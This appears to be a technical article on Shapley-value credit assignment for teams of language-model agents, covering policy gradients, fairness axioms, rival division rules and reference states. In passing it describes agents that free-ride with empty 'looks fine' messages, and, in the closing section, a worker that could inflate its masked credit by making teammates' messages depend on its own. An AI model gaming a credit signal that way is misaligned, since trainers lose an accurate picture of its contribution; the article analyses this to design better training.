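# Shapley-value credit assignment in multi-agent teams

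## How can credit for a team's answer be divided?

Credit assignment is the task of deciding how much each member of a group, or each action, contributed to a shared outcome. It is an old problem in economics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. It now matters for language models too, because developers build systems in which several copies of a model divide a job and produce one answer. The best-known rule for dividing a joint result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It gives each member the average amount by which the result improves when that member joins.

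Suppose a team of three language-model agents answers research questions. Agent A retrieves documents, agent B works out a solution, and agent C checks the solution and can correct it. A grader compares the team's answer with the known one and gives a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score of 1 doesn't show whether A found the decisive document or B already knew the answer and ignored what A found. It also doesn't show whether C caught an error or approved a solution that was already correct.

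### Learning from one shared score

One complete run of the team on one question is a rollout. An agent's policy is its rule for acting, which for a language model means the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, and training changes the weights. In the policy-gradient method, the trainer lets the team run, looks at the score, and adjusts the weights so that whatever the agent wrote becomes more likely after a good score and less likely after a bad one. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the gradient for agent i as

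$$\nabla_{\theta^i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi_{\theta^i}(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)\, R_t\right]$$

Here J is the team's expected reward, θ stands for the agent's weights, and a is the action the agent took at step t after observing o. The discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. Moving the weights along the gradient of the logarithm makes the action more likely. R is the reward the whole team collects from that step on, and it has no index i because every agent gets the same reward.

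In practice, trainers usually replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how much better an action did than an expected baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for language models, uses the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same question as its baseline. If 12 of 16 rollouts are right, the average is 0.75, so a right rollout has an advantage of 0.25 and a wrong one −0.75, before any rescaling. Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out the problem this causes in long tasks, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Similarly, when agents share a reward, one agent's mistake gets the same penalty as its teammates' correct actions.

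Averaged over enough rollouts, this shared signal does point the right way. The trouble is how many rollouts "enough" turns out to be. Yang and Liu, following earlier work by Kuba and colleagues, approximate the variance of one agent's gradient estimate in a team of n agents as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g^i) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (n-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

The first term comes from the agent's own experimentation, and the second from chance variation in the other agents' actions. To keep the error constant, the trainer has to collect more rollouts as the team grows. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of advantages, where only an agent's own contribution belongs in its update and the others' contributions add noise. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*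 (2017) gives an older, artificial example in which each agent chooses between two actions, and the chance that a gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance also falls in that example, so variance alone doesn't reliably measure the harm.

The same noise makes it hard to detect an agent that does nothing. Suppose the team is right 90% of the time when C really checks, and 80% of the time when C only writes "looks fine". The empty message then accompanies a right answer four times out of five, and each time training tends to make that message more likely. Training favors real checking only because right answers follow it slightly more often. In a group of 16 rollouts, half with real checks and half without, the true difference in success rates is 0.10, but the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.18. Reducing that error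 to 0.05 would take about 100 rollouts of each kind. If B's solutions hardly ever need correcting, the true difference is almost zero.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of free-riding in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*. They studied a two-agent team for mathematics in which one agent plans and monitors while the other carries out the reasoning. Training assigned the whole rollout's advantage to every turn. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to that agent's message and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. Afterwards, the reasoning agent had much less than the planner, and it often left its turn blank or repeated the plan. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, went from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems, so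 the training is better described as unhelpful than as harmful.

Besides the shared reward, the training objective contributed to the lazy-agent problem because it divided each rollout's update by its number of turns. Other things equal, each turn of a two-turn rollout moved the weights twice as far as a turn of a four-turn rollout with the same reward, and rollouts with a lazy agent tended to be short. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. This explanation works well for right answers, but for wrong ones a larger update is a heavier penalty, which should discourage short rollouts, although the paper claims the opposite.

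Many training methods leave this risk in place. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists several that give the team's reward to all agents, and notes that one of them does not directly address free-riding. There is good evidence that a shared reward can be enough. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine agents, a "CEO" and as many as eight specialists, using the same advantage for every token that any of them wrote. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Training took a lot of data, with at least 200 groups of 16 rollouts per step and later up to 900 groups. Zarov and colleagues concede that a shared advantage may over- or underestimate what particular agents contributed. They did not train a second version with credit for each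 agent, so nobody knows how much that would have added.

### From coalitions to credit

To divide the score more finely, one has to compare the team with an agent to the team without it. A coalition is any subset of the team, imagined or run without the others. The value function v(S) is the score that coalition S would obtain, here its probability of a correct answer. For the three agents above, let the values be

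- v(B) = 0.4
- v(AB) = 0.8
- v(BC) = 0.5
- v(ABC) = 0.9

and 0 for every other coalition, including A and C together and the empty team. B alone gets 40% of the questions right from memory. A's documents add 40 percentage points, and C's checking adds 10. Without B there is no solution to hand in.

The marginal contribution of agent i to a coalition S is the change in value when it joins, v(S with i) minus v(S). The simplest credit rule, leave-one-out, uses just one of these contributions, the full team's score minus its score without the agent. Reinforcement-learning researchers have long used a version of this rule called the "difference reward". Leave-one-out credit is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for A, 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for B, and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for C.

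These credits add up to 1.4, but the team only scored 0.9. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme example of a team that earns 1 if everyone is present and 0 otherwise. Removing any member lowers the total from 1 to 0, so each has a marginal contribution of 1, and together the credits exceed what the team earned. Leave-one-out credit can also be too small. If the team had two retrievers that always found the same documents, removing either would change nothing, so both would get zero.

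Shapley's solution was to stop privileging the moment when everyone else is already there. Let the agents join one at a time in a random order, and record each agent's marginal contribution at the moment it joins. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i)\big]$$

where P is the set of agents who joined before i. Three agents can join in six orders.

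| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.20** | **0.65** | **0.05** |

Each row adds up to 0.9 because the joining agents together raise the team's score from 0 to 0.9. The averages therefore also add up to 0.9.

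The same quantity has a second form, which goes through coalitions instead of orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w(S)\,\Delta_i(S), \qquad w(S) = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

N is the full team, |S| is the number of agents in S, and Δ is agent i's marginal contribution to S. The weight w(S) is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before agent i. Jackson and colleagues explain that the members of S can arrive before agent i in |S|! orders, and the remaining agents can arrive after it in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three agents, the empty coalition and the coalition of both teammates each have a weight of 1/3, and each single teammate has a weight of 1/6. A's sum is 1/3 × 0 (joining nobody) plus 1/6 × 0.4 (joining B) plus 1/6 × 0 (joining C) plus 1/3 × 0.4 (joining B and C), which is again 0.20.

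The 0.9 consists of 0.4 that B can earn alone, another 0.4 that requires both A and B, and another 0.1 that requires both B and C. The Shapley value gives B its own 0.4 and splits each joint gain equally between the two agents needed for it, so B receives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65. Leave-one-out credit gives each joint gain in full to both partners, which produces the surplus of 0.5.

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives the example of a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who supply the labour. Producing a crop requires both the landlord and the peasants. If every peasant adds the same amount to the crop, the Shapley value gives the landlord half of it and divides the other half among the peasants. B is in the landlord's position here, except that B can also produce something alone. Shapley defined v(S) as what a coalition can be sure of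 winning whatever the other players do, while for a team of agents it is a success rate. Much of the interest in his rule comes from a theorem showing that it is the only division that meets a short list of fairness axioms.

### What a credit score is for

People want credit scores for at least three purposes, and a number that serves one of them can mislead in another.

One purpose of dividing credit is to explain a result. *Shapley Value* (2017), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects, meaning one made before the game is played. A's 0.20 is such an evaluation, summarising what retrieval adds over many questions and several imagined teams. It is not evidence that A's document mattered to a particular answer, since B may have known that answer anyway. Explaining that answer requires values for that question,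 and perhaps for the specific messages the agents exchanged.

An engineer deciding which agent to fix or drop already has a full team, so averaging over random joining orders is not relevant. If dropping C would save money, the relevant figure is its leave-one-out credit of 0.1, because accuracy would fall from 0.9 to 0.8. The Shapley value of 0.05 understates that loss. Neither figure shows how much a better checker could achieve. C's low credit may be a reason to remove it or to rewrite its instructions so that it catches more of the remaining errors. A written diagnosis can be more useful than a number for this decision. Zhang describes LaRe, a method in which a language model explains why each step helped or hurt before the explanation is turned into a reward. Zhang considers these explanations valuable for debugging.

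In training, an agent's credit replaces the shared reward in its update, and it matters little whether the credits add up to the team's score. A useful action must earn the agent more than a useless one would have earned in the same situation, so the credit has to change with what the agent did in each rollout. A fixed share of the team's score does not meet this requirement. If C always received one eighteenth of the score, its Shapley share in the example, its updates would shrink, and an empty "looks fine" would be just as hard to tell from a real check as before.

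*COSAC* (2026) reports a small test of such credit. Four separately trained copies of a small language model answered science questions in turn, each able to read the earlier agents' reasoning. When the reward depended on the team agreeing on the correct answer, training with credit for each agent reached a final team reward of 0.910, against 0.838 for MA-GRPO, a multi-agent version of GRPO. The test used only ten questions, and the error ranges (±0.039 and ±0.043) overlap slightly. At the other end of the range of rewards tested, MA-GRPO had the higher average, again with overlapping error ranges. Credit for each agent seems to have helped most when success depended on agreement.

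## What do the fairness axioms guarantee?

A credit rule turns a value function into one number per agent, and infinitely many such rules exist. Game theorists narrow the choice with axioms, which are conditions that a rule must meet in every game. A game is a set of agents with a value function v. Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies a particular set of four axioms.

### Four axioms and one rule

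Let φ_i(v) be the credit of agent i in the game v, with N again the full team. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, state the axioms formally:

- Efficiency: $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N)$. The credits add up to the team's score.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. Interchangeable agents get equal credit.
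- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition S without i, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. An agent that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Additivity: $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$. If every coalition's score is the sum of its scores in two games, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits in those games.

These definitions assume that the empty team scores 0, but blind guessing on multiple-choice questions scores above 0. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) points out that subtracting v(∅) from every coalition's value does not change any marginal contribution. The credits then add up to the team's gain over guessing.

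Giving each agent an equal share, v(N)/n, satisfies all four axioms except the null-player axiom, because an agent that contributes nothing to any coalition would still receive a share. A shared reward also credits agents that contribute nothing.

The proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms starts with a simple game in which a coalition scores c if it includes every member of some group T, and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine every agent's credit in this game. Agents outside T are null players and get nothing. Agents inside T are interchangeable, so they get equal credit, and by efficiency each gets c/|T|.

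Every other game is a sum of these simple ones. If u_T is the game that pays 1 when all of T is present, then

$$v = \sum_{T} d(T)\,u_T, \qquad d(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} d(R)$$

The number d(T), the "dividend" of T, is what the members of T produce together beyond what smaller groups among them produce. Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, shows that this decomposition is always possible and unique. There are 2ⁿ − 1 games of the form u_T, exactly as many as there are coalition values to match, and none of them is a combination of the others. Additivity then fixes the credit in v:

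$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}$$

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the axioms. In the three-agent example, the dividends are the 0.4 that B earns alone, the joint gain of A and B, and the joint gain of B and C.

Dividends can also be negative. Suppose the team consists of B and two retrievers, A1 and A2, which always find the same documents, with no checker. B alone scores 0.4, B with at least one retriever scores 0.8, and every coalition without B scores 0. Each retriever's pairing with B has a dividend of 0.4. Together, these two dividends count the same gain twice, so the full team has a dividend of −0.4 to correct for it. Each retriever gets 0.4/2 − 0.4/3, or about 0.067, and B gets about 0.667.

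### Young's alternative

The economist Peyton Young derived the Shapley value in 1985 without using additivity. His condition, strong monotonicity, requires that if an agent's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, its credit must be at least as large too. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with efficiency and symmetry. The proof also works with a weaker condition, marginality, which requires an agent's credit to depend only on its own marginal contributions.

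*Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2008) illustrates the argument with three players. Each scores 0 alone, players 1 and 2 together score 3, players 1 and 3 score 1, players 2 and 3 score 2, and all three score 3. The first step in finding player 2's credit raises the score of players 1 and 3 to 2 and the score of the full team to 4. Player 2's marginal contributions, and therefore its credit, stay the same, but players 1 and 2 are now interchangeable. The second step sets the score of every pair to 2 and the score of the full team to 3. This leaves player 3's marginal contributions unchanged and makes all three players interchangeable.

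In this last game everyone gets 1. Player 3 must therefore also get 1 in the middle game, which leaves 3 for players 1 and 2, or 1.5 each. So player 2 gets 1.5 in the original game, which matches the Shapley formula.

Young's version has an advantage when the axioms only have to hold for some games. Pintér notes that Shapley's own axioms do not single out one rule on strictly monotone games, in which a larger coalition always scores more. These games have no null players, so the null-player axiom never applies, and equal shares satisfy all the others. Young's axioms still single out one rule on these games.

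Marginality is also a strong requirement, because it makes an agent's credit depend only on its own marginal contributions. Basteck and Huettner consider this potentially counterintuitive, particularly when the whole team's score changes dramatically. They replace marginality with two conditions on groups. A group's total credit must not rise when the group reassigns value among its own subgroups without changing outsiders' contributions, or when it lowers its own value. Except in teams of two, the Shapley value is again the only rule that satisfies these conditions together with efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom.

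### The axioms in a team of agents

Leave-one-out credit fails efficiency, as the three-agent example showed. A Shapley-based method can also fail it if its values are later adjusted. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to weight three agents in an investment system, and sets negative values to zero because the portfolio cannot hold negative positions. The paper acknowledges that the weights no longer satisfy efficiency. It also describes agents with negative values as superfluous, but a superfluous agent would get exactly zero. An agent with a negative value lowers the score on average, and setting its value to zero makes it indistinguishable from an agent that has no effect.

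The null-player guarantee applies to exact Shapley values, but a team's success rates are estimated from a limited number of runs. Suppose a three-agent team has one useless agent, the empty team always fails, and each coalition with at least one of the other agents succeeds about half the time. With 100 independent runs per coalition, the useless agent's estimated Shapley value has a standard error of about 0.03. The estimate would be off by 0.05 or more about one time in twelve, and 0.05 was the checker's entire credit in the three-agent example. Even an exact Shapley value of zero does not prove that an agent is a null player, because an agent that helps some coalitions and harms others can also have a value of zero.

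Symmetry gives agents equal credit when they have the same effect on the score v. Effort, skill and role matter only through that effect. If a planner writes one line, a solver writes ten pages, and neither can succeed without the other, they get equal credit. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a proposal for training teams of language models, summarises symmetry as "equal agents receive equal credit", which is true only if "equal" means equal in effect on the score.

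Sampling can break symmetry even when every coalition's value is known exactly. Take two identical agents, either of which can do the whole job alone. Whichever joins first gets all the credit, and each joins first in half of all possible orders, so their Shapley values are equal. But if the trainer samples only ten random orders, their estimated values are equal only about a quarter of the time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, found the same problem when pricing training data, where identical examples could receive different estimated values. They propose a looser guarantee that, with a stated probability, interchangeable players' estimates are close to each other and null players' estimates are close to zero.

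Additivity guarantees that if a team's benchmark score is its average over 100 questions, an agent's credit for the benchmark is the average of its credits for the individual questions. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have studied efficiency and symmetry well but paid little attention to additivity. The paper distinguishes additivity from linearity, a stronger condition that allows games to have any weights. Additivity is enough for a plain average, because 100 copies of a game scaled to a hundredth add up to the original game, so each copy must carry a hundredth of the credit. With linearity, a trainer can also score a team on accuracy minus some multiple of its cost, and calculate the two credits separately. Neither property helps with a pass mark. If the team earns 1 for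 at least 80 right answers and 0 otherwise, an agent's credit for passing is not the average of its credits for the questions.

### The choice of game

These guarantees cover only the division of a given v, not the choice of agents, the score, or what it means for an agent to be missing. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines credit relative to a query that specifies the score and what replaces an agent. In its audit of a medical team, agents' contributions to diagnostic accuracy often diverged from their contributions to ethical behaviour, and some agents improved accuracy but made ethical behaviour worse. Each set of Shapley values can satisfy all four axioms even if the query is not one that anyone intended.

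Shapley values also depend on who is listed as a player. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that adding a redundant input to a model changes the credit of the other inputs, although the model's predictions stay the same. Duplicating the retriever has the same effect on a team. A single retriever gets 0.2 and B gets 0.6. With two identical retrievers, the pair gets 0.133 in total and B gets 0.667, although B does nothing new and the team answers as many questions as before. The developer decides whether two copies of a model count as one agent or two, and the axioms hold either way.

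### Rival rules

Other rules give up one of the Shapley value's properties to gain something else. The Banzhaf value averages an agent's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) notes that both values satisfy Young's independence condition. The Banzhaf value also treats interchangeable agents alike, so by Young's theorem it must fail efficiency. For example, if all ten members of a team are essential to a score of 1, each gets only 1/512, and the shares don't add up to the score. Losing efficiency may matter little in training.

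Weighted Shapley values give up symmetry. Each agent has a weight, and the members of a group divide its dividend in proportion to their weights, which is useful if there is an outside reason to favor one agent. Kumar and colleagues discuss a related approach that averages only over orders that place causes before their effects, and they see its sensitivity to prior causal knowledge as a significant limitation. In a pipeline, using only the order in which the agents act could be misleading. For the three-agent team that order is A, B, C, and the retriever would get nothing because its documents are worthless until B arrives.

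The Owen value accounts for groups within the team by averaging only over orders in which the members of each group join one after another. The two retrievers can therefore count as one unit, in which case B's credit returns to 0.6 and the retrievers share 0.2. Agents in different groups may get different credit even if they are interchangeable in v.

The Myerson value accounts for who can communicate with whom. A coalition whose members cannot all reach each other splits into connected parts, and its value is the sum of the parts' separate scores. If A2 can send documents to B only through A1, A2 gets nothing and A1 gets 0.2. Here too, agents with the same effect on the original v can get different credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that classical extensions of the Shapley value suggest that structured teams need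 rules that reflect their structure. The retriever example supports this if the developer's grouping or network describes the team correctly.

The core instead concerns whether any group would do better by leaving. It contains every division of v(N) that gives each coalition at least what it could score alone. No agent can receive more than its leave-one-out credit in such a division, because the others must together receive at least what they could score without it. In the two-retriever team, the only division in the core gives 0.8 to B and nothing to either retriever.

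The core may contain many divisions or none. The nucleolus always selects a single division, by making the surplus of the worst-treated coalition as large as possible, then that of the next worst, and so on. That division is in the core whenever the core is not empty.

If one coalition's value rises and all others stay the same, no member of that coalition loses credit under the Shapley value. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) proves that no rule that always selects from the core can guarantee this for games with four or more players. Under such a rule, agents could improve together during training and one of them could lose credit for it. The core's stability is also of little benefit when a single developer runs all the agents, since they can't leave to form their own team.

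The table shows how the rules divide the two-retriever team's score of 0.8.

| Rule | A1 | A2 | B | Property it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.667 | stability |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | efficiency (it holds here by chance) |
| Banzhaf value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | efficiency |
| Weighted Shapley value, B counting double | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.733 | symmetry |
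| Owen value, retrievers grouped | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | symmetry across groups |
| Myerson value, A2 connected only to A1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | symmetry in the original v |
| Nucleolus | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | additivity and monotonicity |

### Teams whose members hurt one another

Two properties of a game determine how compatible the Shapley value is with stability. A game is superadditive if any two coalitions with no members in common score at least as much together as the sum of their individual scores. In such a game, every agent's Shapley value is at least what the agent could score alone. A game is convex if an agent always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it.

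In a convex game, the Shapley value always lies in the core. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) uses this theorem to call its credit assignment stable. The proof considers any group S and any order in which the teammates join. Each member of S joins when the same members of S are present as if only S were assembling, possibly along with other teammates, so by convexity it adds at least as much value. The members of S therefore receive at least v(S) in total. This holds for every order, so it also holds for the Shapley value, which is the average over all orders.

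The original three-agent team is convex. The two-retriever team is superadditive but not convex, because A2 adds 0.4 when it joins B alone but nothing when A1 is already there. B and A1 together get 0.733 under the Shapley value, less than the 0.8 they would score without A2.

Superadditivity is hard to satisfy in general when a team's value is its success rate. If two agents each answer 60% of questions correctly alone, they would have to answer 120% correctly together. A more suitable condition is the weaker one that a pair should do at least as well as its better member. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this condition in *The Collaboration Tax*, using 32 tasks and 11 language models. They compared one model that saw the whole problem with two copies of the same model that each saw half and had to exchange messages. The pairs did worse in the vast majority of cases, and the weakest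 models lost about half of their solo success.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a failure of the weaker condition, but that depends on what "alone" means. Their solo agent had the whole problem, while each agent in the pair had only half, which was not enough to determine the answer. If the solo agent also had only half, the pair would probably satisfy the condition. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports more direct evidence of harm. Its language-model teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short even when they knew which member was the expert, because they tended to compromise between views, and the problem grew with team size.

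The Shapley value can give positive credit to an agent that lowers the team's score. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 alone, a weaker agent scores 0.5 alone, and together they score 0.7. No division of the 0.7 is stable, because the expert would need at least the 0.9 it scores alone. The Shapley value averages what each agent adds when it joins first and when it joins second, so the expert gets the average of 0.9 and 0.2, which is 0.55, and the weaker agent gets the average of 0.5 and −0.2, which is 0.15. The weaker agent's leave-one-out credit is −0.2, which correctly shows that the team would do better without it.

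*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* treats a negative Shapley value as a sign that an agent diminishes the system's performance. This is reasonable, but an agent with a positive value can still hurt the team that actually runs, even when all four axioms hold.

### Objections to additivity and to the word "fair"

Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games usually has no clear meaning. They quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as one that gives null players nothing and divides the score equally among everyone else. Under that rule, the checker in the three-agent team would get 0.3, as much as the solver.

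Basteck and Huettner agree that additivity has less moral appeal than the other axioms, and both their conditions and Young's make it unnecessary. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) instead shows that the axioms need to hold only for games formed by adding and subtracting the subgames of v (v restricted to some of its players), so there is no need to compare the team with unrelated games. The objection to additivity is weak anyway for a benchmark average, because people calculate it by adding up scores on different questions. It has more force for pass marks and other scores that nobody would naturally add.

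The word "fair" is harder to defend. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* calls its credits fair because they satisfy symmetry, efficiency and the null-player condition. Zhou and colleagues leave efficiency out of their definition of fairness because they consider it unsuitable for machine learning, and they add a condition that a more useful player must get more. In 1967 Shapley described the value more modestly, as an unbiased measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

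The axioms exclude obvious kinds of unfairness, such as crediting an agent that contributes nothing or favoring one of two interchangeable agents. This is a good reason to prefer the Shapley value when credits become payments, for example when several companies supply agents for one product and have agreed on the value function v. It is a weaker reason to use the Shapley value in training, because none of the axioms concerns learning.

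## What counts as the team without an agent?

The Shapley formula needs a score for every coalition, but ordinary use produces a score only for the full team. That is one of eight coalitions for the three-agent team, and one of 64 for a team of six. To score the others, someone has to decide what happens in place of each missing agent. If retriever A is absent, for example, solver B could receive no message, a blank document, or documents from a cheaper retriever. An agent's reference state is whatever takes its place when it is missing.

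### One team, several games

Changing the reference state can change the credits considerably, even when the team stays the same. The table below compares three reference states for A. If B or C is missing, the team skips that agent's step. C adds 0.1 whenever B is present, and the full team scores 0.9 in every row.

| What B receives when A is missing | B's score with that input | A's credit | B's credit | C's credit |
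|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message, so B answers from memory | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| A blank document, which confuses B | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Documents from a weaker retriever | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

All four axioms hold in every row. A gets little credit in the last row because the weaker retriever finds most of the same documents. If it found exactly the same ones, A would be a null player and get none, however much B relied on retrieval.

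Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the same problem when Shapley values are used to divide a model's prediction among its input features. In one example, the model predicts y² and never uses the other input, x. When x and y are both 5, the prediction is 25, while the average prediction is about 2.5. If a missing feature takes a fixed baseline value, x gets no credit. Another common method averages the predictions for all data points that match the known features. In this data, x is 5 only when y is 5, so knowing either x or y gives a prediction of 25, and x gets half of the difference between 25 and the average.

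The uniqueness theorem still selects one division once v is fixed, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far in concluding that such disagreements make it meaningless. If no single reference state is obviously right, a developer can average the credits over several. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows that this is equivalent to calculating the credits once for the averaged game. With equal weight on "no message" and the weaker retriever, A would get 0.125.

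### Six ways to take an agent away

Researchers have used at least six kinds of reference state for agents.

| Intervention | What stays fixed | What later agents read | Question the credit answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action | The others' actions at that moment | The results of the default | Was this action better than the default? |
| Average over the agent's own actions | The others' actions at that moment | The results of what the agent might have done | Was this action better than the agent's usual behaviour? |
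| Masking its text in a finished run | Everything the others wrote | The old run with a gap in it | Did the answer still need this text after the others had used it? |
| Deleting it and rerunning | The task and the others' models and prompts | New messages, written without the agent | How much worse would the team do without it? |
| Swapping its model | Role, prompt, tools and connections | Another model's message | How much does this role depend on its current model? |
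| Changing its prompt | Role, model, tools and connections | The same model's message under new instructions | How much would the new prompt help? |

Default actions come from work on systems in which doing nothing has an obvious meaning. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, studied routers that share network links. In one of their examples, a link costs 1 with one packet on it and 8 with two, so the second packet adds 7 to the total cost compared with the natural default of sending no packet. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives a general definition, in which the agent's part of the system's history takes an arbitrary fixed value, such as zero. The altered history need not be one the system could produce. That works if the score is a formula, which can be evaluated on an impossible history. A downstream language model, however,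 has to read actual text, and it may react to a strange gap in ways unrelated to the missing agent.

The choice of default doesn't change which action training favors. Suppose again that the team is right 90% of the time when C really checks and 80% when C writes "looks fine". With "looks fine" as the default, a real check earns 0.1 and "looks fine" earns 0. With a real check as the default, a real check earns 0 and "looks fine" earns −0.1. A real check earns 0.1 more either way. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that, in general, difference rewards stay aligned with the team's reward whatever default the designer picks. The default does affect how noisy the learning signal is, and it matters a great deal if someone uses the credits to compare agents or pay them.

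Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that a good default is often hard to choose, and that each agent's difference reward requires an extra simulation. Their method, COMA, instead compares an action with the average of everything the agent might have done:

$$A^i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi^i(a' \mid o^i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-i}, a')\big)$$

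Q is a learned prediction of the team's future reward in situation s when the agents take the joint action **a**. The sum averages Q over agent i's possible actions a′, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each one, with the other agents' actions held fixed. If C checks half the time, a check earns 0.05 and "looks fine" earns −0.05.

By construction, these credits average zero for every agent. An excellent solver that always performs at its usual level gets zero credit, and so does a useless one. The method can identify which actions an agent should repeat, but not which agent the team depends on.

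COMA's sum also requires a short list of possible actions. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, studies simulated cars whose steering angle can take any value in a range. Averaging over randomly chosen angles works poorly because the learned Q is unreliable for actions the car has rarely tried. Huang's method instead draws a default from the car's past actions, so the default changes as the car learns. A single draw worked better than an average of several. However, the draw doesn't depend on the current situation, so an angle that was sensible on an open road can replace one chosen in front of an obstacle.

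Messages vary even more than steering angles. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3 that keeps the conversation up to a given message, samples alternative messages from the same agent, and compares how the team does after each one. The reference is again the agent's own behaviour, but represented by only a few samples.

### Masking, rerunning and reading the trace

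Suppose agent A finds a date in a document, B quotes the date in its solution, and C approves the solution. B does not know the date from memory. A's credit depends heavily on what happens to B's message when A's message is removed.

If the trainer masks A's text in the finished run, B's message still contains the date, so the final answer is still right and A's credit is zero. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses masking in SHARP, a method for training a planner that hands subtasks to workers. A worker's credit is the score of the run minus the score of the same run with the worker masked, preserving the environment, the other agents and their interactions. This is leave-one-out credit for a single run, although the paper presents it as an approximation of the Shapley value. Since the score is 0 or 1, a worker's credit can only be −1, 0 or 1.

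Masking also loses the alignment that default actions guarantee. With a default action, the comparison score doesn't depend on what the agent actually did, but in a masked run it does, because the remaining messages were replies to the agent. A worker could therefore raise its credit without improving any answers. For instance, it could get the others to write "use the date above" instead of the date itself, which would make their messages useless when its own are masked.

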